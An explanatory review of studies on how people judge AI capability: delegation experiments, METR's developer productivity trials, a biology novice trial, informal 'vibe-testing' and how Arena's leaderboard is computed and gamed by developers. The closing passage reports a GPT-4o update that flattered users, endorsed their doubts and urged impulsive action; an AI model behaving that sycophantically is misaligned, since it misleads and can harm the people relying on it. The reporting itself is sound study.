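In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a random person or an AI, and learned each time whether the answer was right. The AI solved 66% of both grade-school and high-school problems, while people solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones. The best policy was therefore to give grade-school problems to people and high-school problems to the AI. After the 60 rounds, participants made one final choice covering ten problems of each kind.

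Some of them saw an AI called Morgan, with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. Others saw the same system under the name "black box", with no human touches. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black box group. Fewer people chose the best policy with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

Many people still chose wrongly after 60 rounds, but projection isn't the only possible reason. If a participant split the 30 grade-school problems evenly between people and the AI, the AI would come out level or ahead about 30% of the time by luck alone. Some of those who gave Morgan everything may therefore have drawn a sensible conclusion from misleading results. The mistake also made little difference to the number of right answers, since giving the AI everything would yield 13.2 out of 20 on average, against 14.4 for the best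 policy.

Such luck should affect both groups equally, so it doesn't explain why over-adoption was more common with the human-like presentation. But the groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier round with 309 people, full adoption was also less common with the black box, but people were no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think those participants had misjudged which problems people found harder, and labelled the problems by school level in the second round. The black-box presentation also made people expect less of the AI in general, though the effect on adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

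A trivia experiment found that people learn only some things about an AI quickly. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose language models that were roughly as accurate as the human partners.

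Workers who received no feedback expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, and a human partner by 0.8. Those who saw the true scores after every set adjusted their expectations mostly within the first four to six sets. After all the feedback, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

The researchers then analysed the estimates with item response theory, which exam designers use to work out test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of scores. Applied to estimated scores, it shows how able people think a partner is in each topic. The workers noticed that their AI partners were better at some topics than others. But they expected an AI's abilities in different topics to be far more closely correlated than a person's, although the true scores varied across topics in much the same way for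 both. After 16 rounds, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average.

These workers learned the AI's general level within a few rounds but were slow to learn where it was weak, even though they got immediate, accurate scores, which ordinary users rarely get. This made them more like judge A in the first section, who knew the overall success rate and gave every task the same number.

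Everyday use doesn't seem to do better. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people to make decisions about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, and then to predict what an AI would choose on a user's behalf. The researchers compared the predictions with GPT-4o's choices. Given 100 tokens to share with a stranger, people gave away 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. In a gamble with poor odds, people bet 32 tokens and predicted that the AI would bet 36, but it bet 12. In every problem where both people's and the AI's choices were available, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices.

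Individual participants also expected the AI to be as generous or as cautious as they had been. Neither those who used generative AI at least two days a week nor those who paid for it predicted its choices better than the rest. This comparison is only a correlation, and their experience may have been irrelevant to the task, since few people use a chatbot to divide tokens with strangers.

About 11% of participants copied text from the page during the experiment, and their prediction errors were roughly 15% smaller than other participants'. He and colleagues suspect that some of them had pasted the problems into a chatbot. If so, trying the actual question was more useful than general familiarity with chatbots, which fits the case for testing a chatbot on the work it will be given.

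### Judging an answer by how it reads

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answer by reading it, without feedback. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

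Participants could barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they rated the right answer higher about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which chatbots don't normally show users, ranked 75% to 78% of such pairs correctly. These probabilities therefore contained usable information about likely mistakes that the models' explanations didn't convey.

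Participants also thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. The team deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 got 50%. A participant whose expectations came from ordinary questions would overestimate the models' accuracy on this set. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants found it so hard to tell good answers from bad.

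In a second experiment, the models gave explanations of different lengths, with medians of 115 and 34 words for GPT-3.5. The longer explanations also misled participants, making them more confident but no better at spotting errors. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, as they should. When the team looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' judgements were more accurate. People can therefore use expressions of doubt when these reflect the model's confidence, but the default explanations contained too few of them.

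Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they rejected it, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. A chemist might judge the chemistry answers much better, but the experiment had no such group.

Heavy users may well learn to recognise a chatbot's writing from the phrases it often uses and how it structures paragraphs. That is a different skill from judging what the chatbot can do. Its right and wrong answers share the same style, so a reader can be certain that a chatbot wrote a legal summary without knowing whether the summary is correct.

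### Judging one's own work with AI

People who solve a problem with a chatbot have to judge the combined result of their own effort and the chatbot's. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use AI on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and compared their estimated scores with their real ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a later paper that discusses the work, illustrates the result with a gain of about three points from using AI and an overestimate of about four. On those figures, people were right that AI had helped but overestimated how well they had done. A second study with 452 people had similar results.

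As Renstrom (2026) describes the finding, people with higher AI literacy tended to be more confident about their performance and judged it less accurately. This is a correlation, and knowing how AI works isn't the same as having tested it professionally. Still, it is evidence that general knowledge of AI isn't enough to make someone a careful judge of their own results.

Some of the overestimation may have little to do with AI, since people tend to rate themselves slightly above average anyway. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* addresses this by comparing participants who made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of AI help or none. Those who worked unaided had the closest match between confidence and accuracy. AI help seems to make self-assessment harder, perhaps because people who do less of the reasoning have less basis for judging how well they did.

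Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that stopping at a single prompt limited ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realised. Someone who stops there can both overrate their own score and underrate the chatbot, because they never see what further prompts would have produced.

### Old models and missing experts

The models in these experiments date from before 2025, so the results about their abilities are out of date. ChatGPT 3.5's equal success on easy and hard maths problems is not evidence of how well a model from 2026 does maths, and GPT-4o's generosity with tokens may not carry over to its successors. However, what is difficult for AI still doesn't match what is difficult for people, at least on the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

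The effects of human projection have probably changed too. A user who trusted ChatGPT 3.5 with easy maths problems would have got a wrong answer about one time in five. The best models of 2026 rarely get that benchmark's easy questions wrong, even on a single try, so it is much safer to expect a current model to succeed at something easy, although the rare failures may surprise people more.

The findings about people are likely to last longer than those about AI. He and colleagues measured whether people with different preferences made different predictions about the same AI, and those differences would exist whatever the AI chose. People also projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly, which suggests a general habit of thought. But how wrong the average prediction is depends on the model. When the researchers compared the same predictions with the choices of smaller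 models, a few were closer to the AI's choice than to the human one.

None of these experiments compared ordinary users with AI researchers or specialists in the subject being tested. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues name the lack of experts as a limitation and call for work with professionals who use AI regularly. The closest substitutes were the frequent users in the token experiment and the people with high AI literacy in the law-test study, and neither group judged better than the rest. But someone who uses a chatbot twice a week has far less experience with models than someone who tests them professionally. The experiments give good reasons to doubt the public's generalisations from a few answers, but they can't show that experts generalise any better. Testing that would require both groups to predict the same model's answers to the same questions.

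## Trials that compare users' and experts' estimates with measured results

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Users and outside experts estimated how much AI tools change the time programmers need for their ordinary work, and researchers measured the change. Because the trial measured time, it tested how useful the tools were to particular people, not the most that the models could do.

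### Four estimates of one number

The users were 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years.

Each developer listed repairs and new features they wanted to make anyway, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks could be done with AI, nearly always by a simulated coin toss. On 136 tasks, the developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time. They had to do the other 110 tasks without AI.

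The researchers then fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error,

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's advance estimate of the time without AI. Including F corrects for the coin having put slightly harder tasks on the AI side. The change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. It came to +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%, so the tasks took longer with AI. Without the correction, the average times differ by 34%.

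| Who estimated | How | Change in time with AI | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | From a description of the trial | −39% | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts | From a description of the trial | −38% | 62 minutes |
| The developers, beforehand | Two times for each task | −24% | 76 minutes |
| The developers, afterwards | One question in an exit survey | −20% | 80 minutes |
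| Measured result | | +19% | 119 minutes |

The machine-learning experts included staff of leading AI companies. Both groups of experts knew which projects were taking part and how much experience the developers had with AI, and they were paid up to $50, or in some cases $100, depending on the accuracy of their forecasts. Their forecasts were in line with earlier experiments, two of which had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. But those experiments used artificial tasks, whereas the projects in this trial averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. The experts may have started from the earlier results and adjusted too little for the difference.

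Chance is unlikely to explain errors this large. Even if the true effect was only +2%, the developers' forecast was too optimistic by 26 percentage points and the machine-learning experts' by 40. However, all 88 experts were forecasting the same result, so their shared error is much weaker evidence than 88 errors about different results would be. They also gave single figures instead of probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

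The slowdown also understates what the models could do. In preliminary tests by Becker and colleagues, autonomous agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to tasks from several of the same projects, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. The developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and more than half of the developers said they often had to make major changes to its code. An expert who knew only that the model could write working code could reasonably have predicted that these developers would save time, but they took longer.

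### Why using the tools did not correct the users

The developers' estimate moved by four percentage points over the study, but it would have had to move by 43 to match the measured result. Even the four-point change may mean little, because the developers estimated each task separately beforehand and gave one overall figure afterwards.

One likely reason is that they never saw the same task done both with and without AI. A developer who finishes a repair in two hours with AI can't see that it might have taken an hour and forty minutes without it.

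METR's developers may also have mistaken lower effort for saved time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,237 US adults on simple tasks, such as finding the spelling errors in a sentence. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, either alone or with GPT-4o. The predictions for working alone were about right, but people using AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. Overall, they were no faster than people working alone, yet they reported less mental effort. If easier work feels faster, people will think a tool saved them time when it only reduced their effort. Some of METR's developers also said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor.

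Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, then tested whether using AI corrects the belief. People in these experiments predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. In the last experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone. Those who had used AI were afterwards more likely to think it was faster, and they chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% in the other group. The researchers picked tasks that take under five minutes, so the small saving doesn't show how useful AI is for longer work. The last experiment also tested the effect of very little experience with AI, only two tasks.

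METR's developers had far more practice, and it doesn't seem to have helped. The slowdown was much the same across their first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours had worked faster with AI, which suggested that long practice might help. After publication, a second developer reported having used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed that developer down, and adding their tasks to the over-50-hour group reduced the group's apparent speedup from about 25% to roughly zero.

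### Knowing which tasks to hand over

The developers, unlike judge A in the Brier score example, had some ability to tell which tasks AI suited better, but their average estimate of the time it would save was badly wrong. The more time they expected AI to save on a task, the less it slowed them down, and it did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted a saving of a third or more.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4, then the most capable model available. About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, from the first concepts to the marketing text. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and scored about a third higher for quality.

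The other half of the consultants had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential to grow. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in interview notes. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone gave it only the instructions and the files. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting.

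The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but people evidently didn't learn from the introduction when to distrust the model. The AI users' answers scored higher for coherence, even though more of them were wrong.

The consultants made no forecasts, so their misjudgement can only be inferred from how they used the model. The researchers chose the brand question because GPT-4 failed at it, so the drop in accuracy can't show how common such tasks are. A model from 2026 might well solve it. But the consultants were working in their own profession, on the kind of case their firm uses in job interviews, and many still didn't notice that GPT-4 had led them to a wrong answer.

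### Why the slowdown is out of date

METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when allowed to use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these numbers alone don't establish that AI saved time.

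These results probably understate the saving, however, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 20 minutes each. Using AI for all ten would reduce the average time by 32%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial because random assignment might require doing them without AI, the trial will find no saving.

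Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held tasks back for this reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Others refused to join, probably partly because pay had been cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Some also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

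The tasks that developers withheld were probably the ones on which AI would have saved the most time, because the first trial found that developers can tell, to some extent, which tasks AI helps with most. Their refusals may still reflect the optimism that the same trial found to be mistaken, so they may have overestimated how much time AI would save.

METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The 19% slowdown was measured with old models, and METR no longer treats it as the current effect of AI on programming. The finding that people misjudged those tools still stands, but whether they misjudge the newer ones as badly is unknown, because the second trial produced no reliable figure to compare their estimates with.

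### What people report about their own gains

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because people take on work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour, although the project hardly needs one.

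Tripling speed cuts time by two-thirds, far more than either trial measured. The respondents had different jobs and tools from the people in the trials, so the gap doesn't directly measure their error. But METR gives several reasons to doubt their estimates. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and respondents who used AI more also reported larger gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

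The respondents also recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial was under way. The developers in that trial had a similar view of their speed. They believed AI cut their time by 20%, which means working 1.25 times as fast. This agreement doesn't show that the recalled gain is accurate, because the trial found that the developers took longer with AI. For March 2027, the median respondent expected a gain of 2.5 times.

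METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards the explanation that they had learned from the 2025 result to distrust their impressions, but they may have overcorrected. Their work may also suit AI less well. METR suggests that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased about individual employees' gains. That seems worth trying, but people who don't do the work can also misjudge the gains, as economists did in their 2025 forecasts.

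### Laboratory novices and the experts who predicted their results

Experts also recorded forecasts for a trial outside programming. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76). After eight weeks, four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) had completed a core set of three tasks. The difference was not significant.

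So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect of AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, the AI group was an estimated 1.4 times as likely as the other group to succeed on a typical task, with plausible values from 0.74 to 2.62.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The table gives the median forecasts. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

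| | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Measured result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, but they also expected AI to double the success rate. The virologists' largest error was expecting almost a third of novices to succeed without AI, perhaps because experienced laboratory workers forget how hard the work is for beginners. Their forecasts imply that AI would add about ten percentage points, not much more than the superforecasters' eight. Their expertise therefore didn't help them predict the success rates, though it may not have made them much worse at judging what AI would add.

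Five of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, and the superforecasters' estimate of 8% may have been exactly right. Their estimate of 16% for the AI group is above that group's range of 2% to 13%. The ranking of the forecasters is less certain, because the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

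Overestimates like these may not be specific to AI. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science trials. But most forecasters have recently underestimated progress in AI benchmark scores, so an expert can underestimate how fast models will improve and still overestimate how much a given model will help a beginner.

Part of the reason is that a trial with human users measures the model and the user together, according to a METR commentary (2026) by a co-author of the biology trial. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet 40% of the novices with AI never uploaded a picture, and many may have been slow to learn how to use it well. The trial may therefore underestimate what the same models could do for a more practised user. A benchmark score can overestimate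 how well beginners will do with AI if it is used as a forecast, because experts wrote the questions and a beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a bad answer.

Unlike the programmers, the novices using AI became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that it was helping them, which moved their opinions towards the measured result. Those without AI moved away from that result, becoming more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues didn't score these opinions for accuracy, so the comparison is loose. But the novices could submit work as often as they liked and find out whether it had passed, so they could see when the AI's advice hadn't worked. METR's programmers nearly always finished their tasks, and finishing didn't show them that they could have worked faster without AI.

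## How people test chatbots informally and what pooled testing adds

Almost everyone who wants to know whether a new model is any good tests it informally rather than running a trial with a control group. Users and researchers call this vibe-testing when people choose both the prompts and the criteria to suit themselves. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media about how they do it, and collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles.

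The survey's respondents were enthusiasts, and 92% of them used AI every day. AI experts made up 47% and other technical people another 47%. The remaining 6%, or three people, were counted as non-technical, though they had described themselves as "somewhat technical". The results are therefore very weak evidence of how the general public tests chatbots.

Of these respondents, 82% had vibe-tested a model. About three-quarters usually tried tasks from their own work, and two-thirds compared answers from different models. Only 39% usually ran the same prompt more than once. Half improvised their prompts, and 10% had a consistent set. Someone who improvises new prompts for each new model can't easily tell whether better answers come from a better model or from easier prompts.

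When Itzhak and colleagues asked whether a model had ever felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested, 86% said yes. People who try many models will probably meet at least one such surprise, so this doesn't necessarily mean there is a serious mismatch. Half chose 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked how closely their impressions matched published results in general. Fewer than half were sure they knew the published scores of the models they used.

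### What people test and how they judge it

Itzhak and colleagues divide vibe-testing into choosing what to test and choosing how to judge the answer. In one of their examples, a reviewer for the website Tom's Guide wanted an explanation based on cooking for readers without technical knowledge, and judged the answers partly on how clear and familiar they felt. A programmer might give the same prompt and find the same answer too long.

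The team then simulated both choices. They took 100 short programming problems from the MBPP+ benchmark and had an AI rewrite each one as four imaginary users might have phrased it. AI judges compared two models' answers from each user's point of view. If only one model had solved the problem, it won automatically. Otherwise the winner depended on qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's work, weighted by how much that user cared about each. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model.

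| Simulated user | Original prompt | Reworded, with nothing about the user | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original prompts, GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B ranged from 1% when the judge applied an intermediate learner's preferences to 91% when it applied a developer's. Correctness can't explain this range, because if either model had often been the only one to solve a problem, it would have won more often with the user who favoured the other model. The difference was mostly in style. GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length, like a tutor. Once the prompt showed that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 usually won.

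So someone who types a bare prompt is partly judging a model's default style, which may change if they add a sentence about themselves. Knowing the default style is useful when choosing a model, but it is little evidence of which model can solve harder problems. The result also depends on which models are compared. Rewriting the prompts made much less difference when the researchers compared two sizes of the Qwen model.

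The reversals rest on the verdicts of AI judges, which people have barely checked. Six graduate students compared 32 pairs of answers and agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. They agreed less often on the rewritten prompts, of which there were only eight. Itzhak and colleagues call that part of the check inconclusive and acknowledge that the shifts may partly reflect the AI judges' preferences.

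### Which versions the public has tried

Most people have much less experience than these enthusiasts. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Gallup found that, as of August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. So about four in ten employees who use AI at work do so less than a few times a week.

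Their experience is also concentrated on a few products. In Pew's survey, as reported by The Next Web (2026), 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT, 24% had used Google's Gemini and 6% had used Claude. Someone who has used only ChatGPT may know it well but has no basis for comparing it with the others.

Only 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use, according to the public broadcaster CPTV. More people have access to a paid version through their job. In an April survey by Ipsos (2026), 33% of people who used AI for work had a service from their employer, and another 11% combined one with a personal service. The survey grouped together the half who used their own subscription or none, so it doesn't show how many relied on free versions.

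The research group Epoch AI, in a survey with Ipsos, found that people with employer-paid subscriptions were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free tiers. As in Karpathy's account, the two groups differ in both which version they use and what they use it for, so the gap between their opinions doesn't measure the gap between the products. Free users may also get more than one version. In 2026, OpenAI's free tier allowed ten messages to the default model every five hours before switching to a weaker one.

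An opinion of a chatbot can also outlast the version it was based on. Arena, a site that ranks models, added Claude Opus 4.6 to its main text ranking on 6 February 2026 and versions 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 by 25 September, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Someone who still judged Claude by their experience with Opus 4.6 in February would by then have been relying on a model four versions behind.

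Sometimes a model changes but its name doesn't. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Two people who had used GPT-4o at different times could therefore disagree about its manner and both be right. Many people who don't use chatbots still have opinions about them, which may come from an attempt years ago or from a failure that spread because it was funny.

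### Pooling votes from many testers

Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later known as LMArena, pools informal tests from many people. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or declare a tie (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*). Arena then calculates each model's score from all the votes.

Counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that the chance of voters preferring model A to model B is

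β_A / (β_A + β_B).

On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, this becomes

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the models' scores. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, set out both formulas. If A leads B by 100 points, its expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. If B also leads C by 100 points, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared them. A lead of 10 points means a win rate of only 51.4%, so small differences in rank are often unimportant.

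Pooling fixes several weaknesses of personal tests. The prompts come from many people, and voters can't simply favour a famous brand. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a public score. Against evenly matched opponents, 1,000 votes give a win rate accurate to within about three percentage points, or roughly 22 Elo points, which is far more precise than one person could manage with ten prompts.

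Pooling votes doesn't correct an error that most voters share. Voters often have no answer key, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them. A high score means that a model often produces answers people prefer. That may be a good guide to capability on questions where most voters can see which answer is right, but it is a worse guide on difficult legal or medical questions.

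In November 2025 Arena introduced a ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that showed expert-level reasoning and specificity. Arena says these prompts separate models more sharply. But it selects them by their content, and a person who asks a difficult question may not be able to judge the answer.

Voters may sometimes recognise an unnamed chatbot from its writing. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges to rate traits such as tone and formatting in answers from Arena. A simple statistical model using only these ratings could identify which of two chatbots had written which answer 80% of the time, but it could predict which answer the user preferred only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

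### Separating style from substance

Arena's own researchers investigated why some small models ranked so high. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features of each answer's style to the calculation. In simplified form, with length as the only feature, their equation is

log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + γz,

where s_A and s_B are the models' strengths, z is the difference in length divided by the total length of both answers, and γ is the effect of length on votes. Dividing by the total makes a difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) matter more between short answers. It gives a z of about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists.

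Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Anyone who read the original ranking as a measure of capability would have overrated the two small models.

The correction may also remove credit for some real quality because, as Li and colleagues point out, an answer that reasons step by step may be both longer and better. An equation fitted to past votes can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the reasoning. Randomly varying the length of otherwise similar answers would be a stronger test, and Li and colleagues say they hope to run one.

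New biases can appear when the voting method changes. In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Because Arena had thousands of votes, it could measure both biases, and it corrected for them in May. A person comparing two chatbots at home would probably not notice that they preferred whichever answer came first.

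### An average ranking may not suit one user

Even an unbiased average could hide large differences between users. Gârbacea and colleagues ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena voters and compared each personal ranking with the overall one. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo updates, which adjust scores after each vote, and only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. They concluded that many users' preferences differ fundamentally from the crowd's.

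That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. The voters entered an average of 59 different prompts each, and there were 20 models to rank. If each prompt led to one comparison, each model appeared only about six times per voter, so luck alone would change the order of models in many of the rankings. The large gap between the two methods, which used the same votes, also suggests that the personal rankings were unstable. A fairer comparison would rank the models using 59 votes drawn at random from the whole crowd and check how well that ranking matched the overall one.

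Users probably do differ, since they have different jobs and tastes. But it is hard for one person to rank many models through casual use. In the same data, even people who had voted dozens of times hadn't voted enough to do it reliably. They would learn more by comparing two or three promising models on their own work.

### How developers can influence the ranking

A high rank on Arena is good publicity, so developers have a reason to aim for it. Singh and colleagues analysed data on about two million votes and 243 models, and found that Arena had let some companies test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Each version's score depends partly on luck, so the highest of 27 scores will tend to be too high.

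The team demonstrated this by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the error bars overlapped and the gap was just noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose which score to keep will keep the higher one, even if it is higher only by chance.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much this luck can add. Singh and colleagues ran simulations to estimate it. One passage of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but another reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that these numbers depended on a spread of scores the team chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

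A rough calculation supports a figure closer to Arena's. If 27 identical versions each had error bars of 20 points either way, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. It would appear to win 53% of the time against an equal opponent, instead of 50%. A 20-point gain is enough to pass several closely ranked models, but it wouldn't make a weak model look like a leading one.

Collecting new votes reduces the effect of luck on a model's ranking, but not the advantage of matching voters' tastes. If Meta picks the version that Arena voters like most, new voters there will probably like it too. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on its ranking was customised for human preference. Arena then added the version Meta had released for download, since people who chose Llama 4 because of its ranking would have got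 a different model from the one ranked.

Developers can also train on data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received 30%. They also found that training a model on a mix with 70% Arena data instead of none raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but improved it little on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI judge had scored this test, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. Still, the result suggests that a developer can make a model much better at one style of test without making it much more capable.

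Both sides have something at stake. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena, and Arena was defending its reputation. Arena says that any developer could test as many versions as its system had room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address companies choosing their best score.

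Arena still allows developers to test several versions of a model before release. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of models tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct most of the inflation that comes from picking a version that scored well by luck, but companies can still choose a version for its appeal to Arena's voters.

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents by what happens when people use them, such as whether users download the files or express disapproval. These measures can mislead too. One originally measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so an agent that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena changed the calculation in September.

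### An update that users liked and some experts doubted

OpenAI can pool reactions from its users on a far larger scale. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by spring 2025. That April, the company released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

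OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its formal evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version, and those with the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's staff also did what they call "vibe checks", in which experienced model designers spend a lot of time talking to a new model. Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

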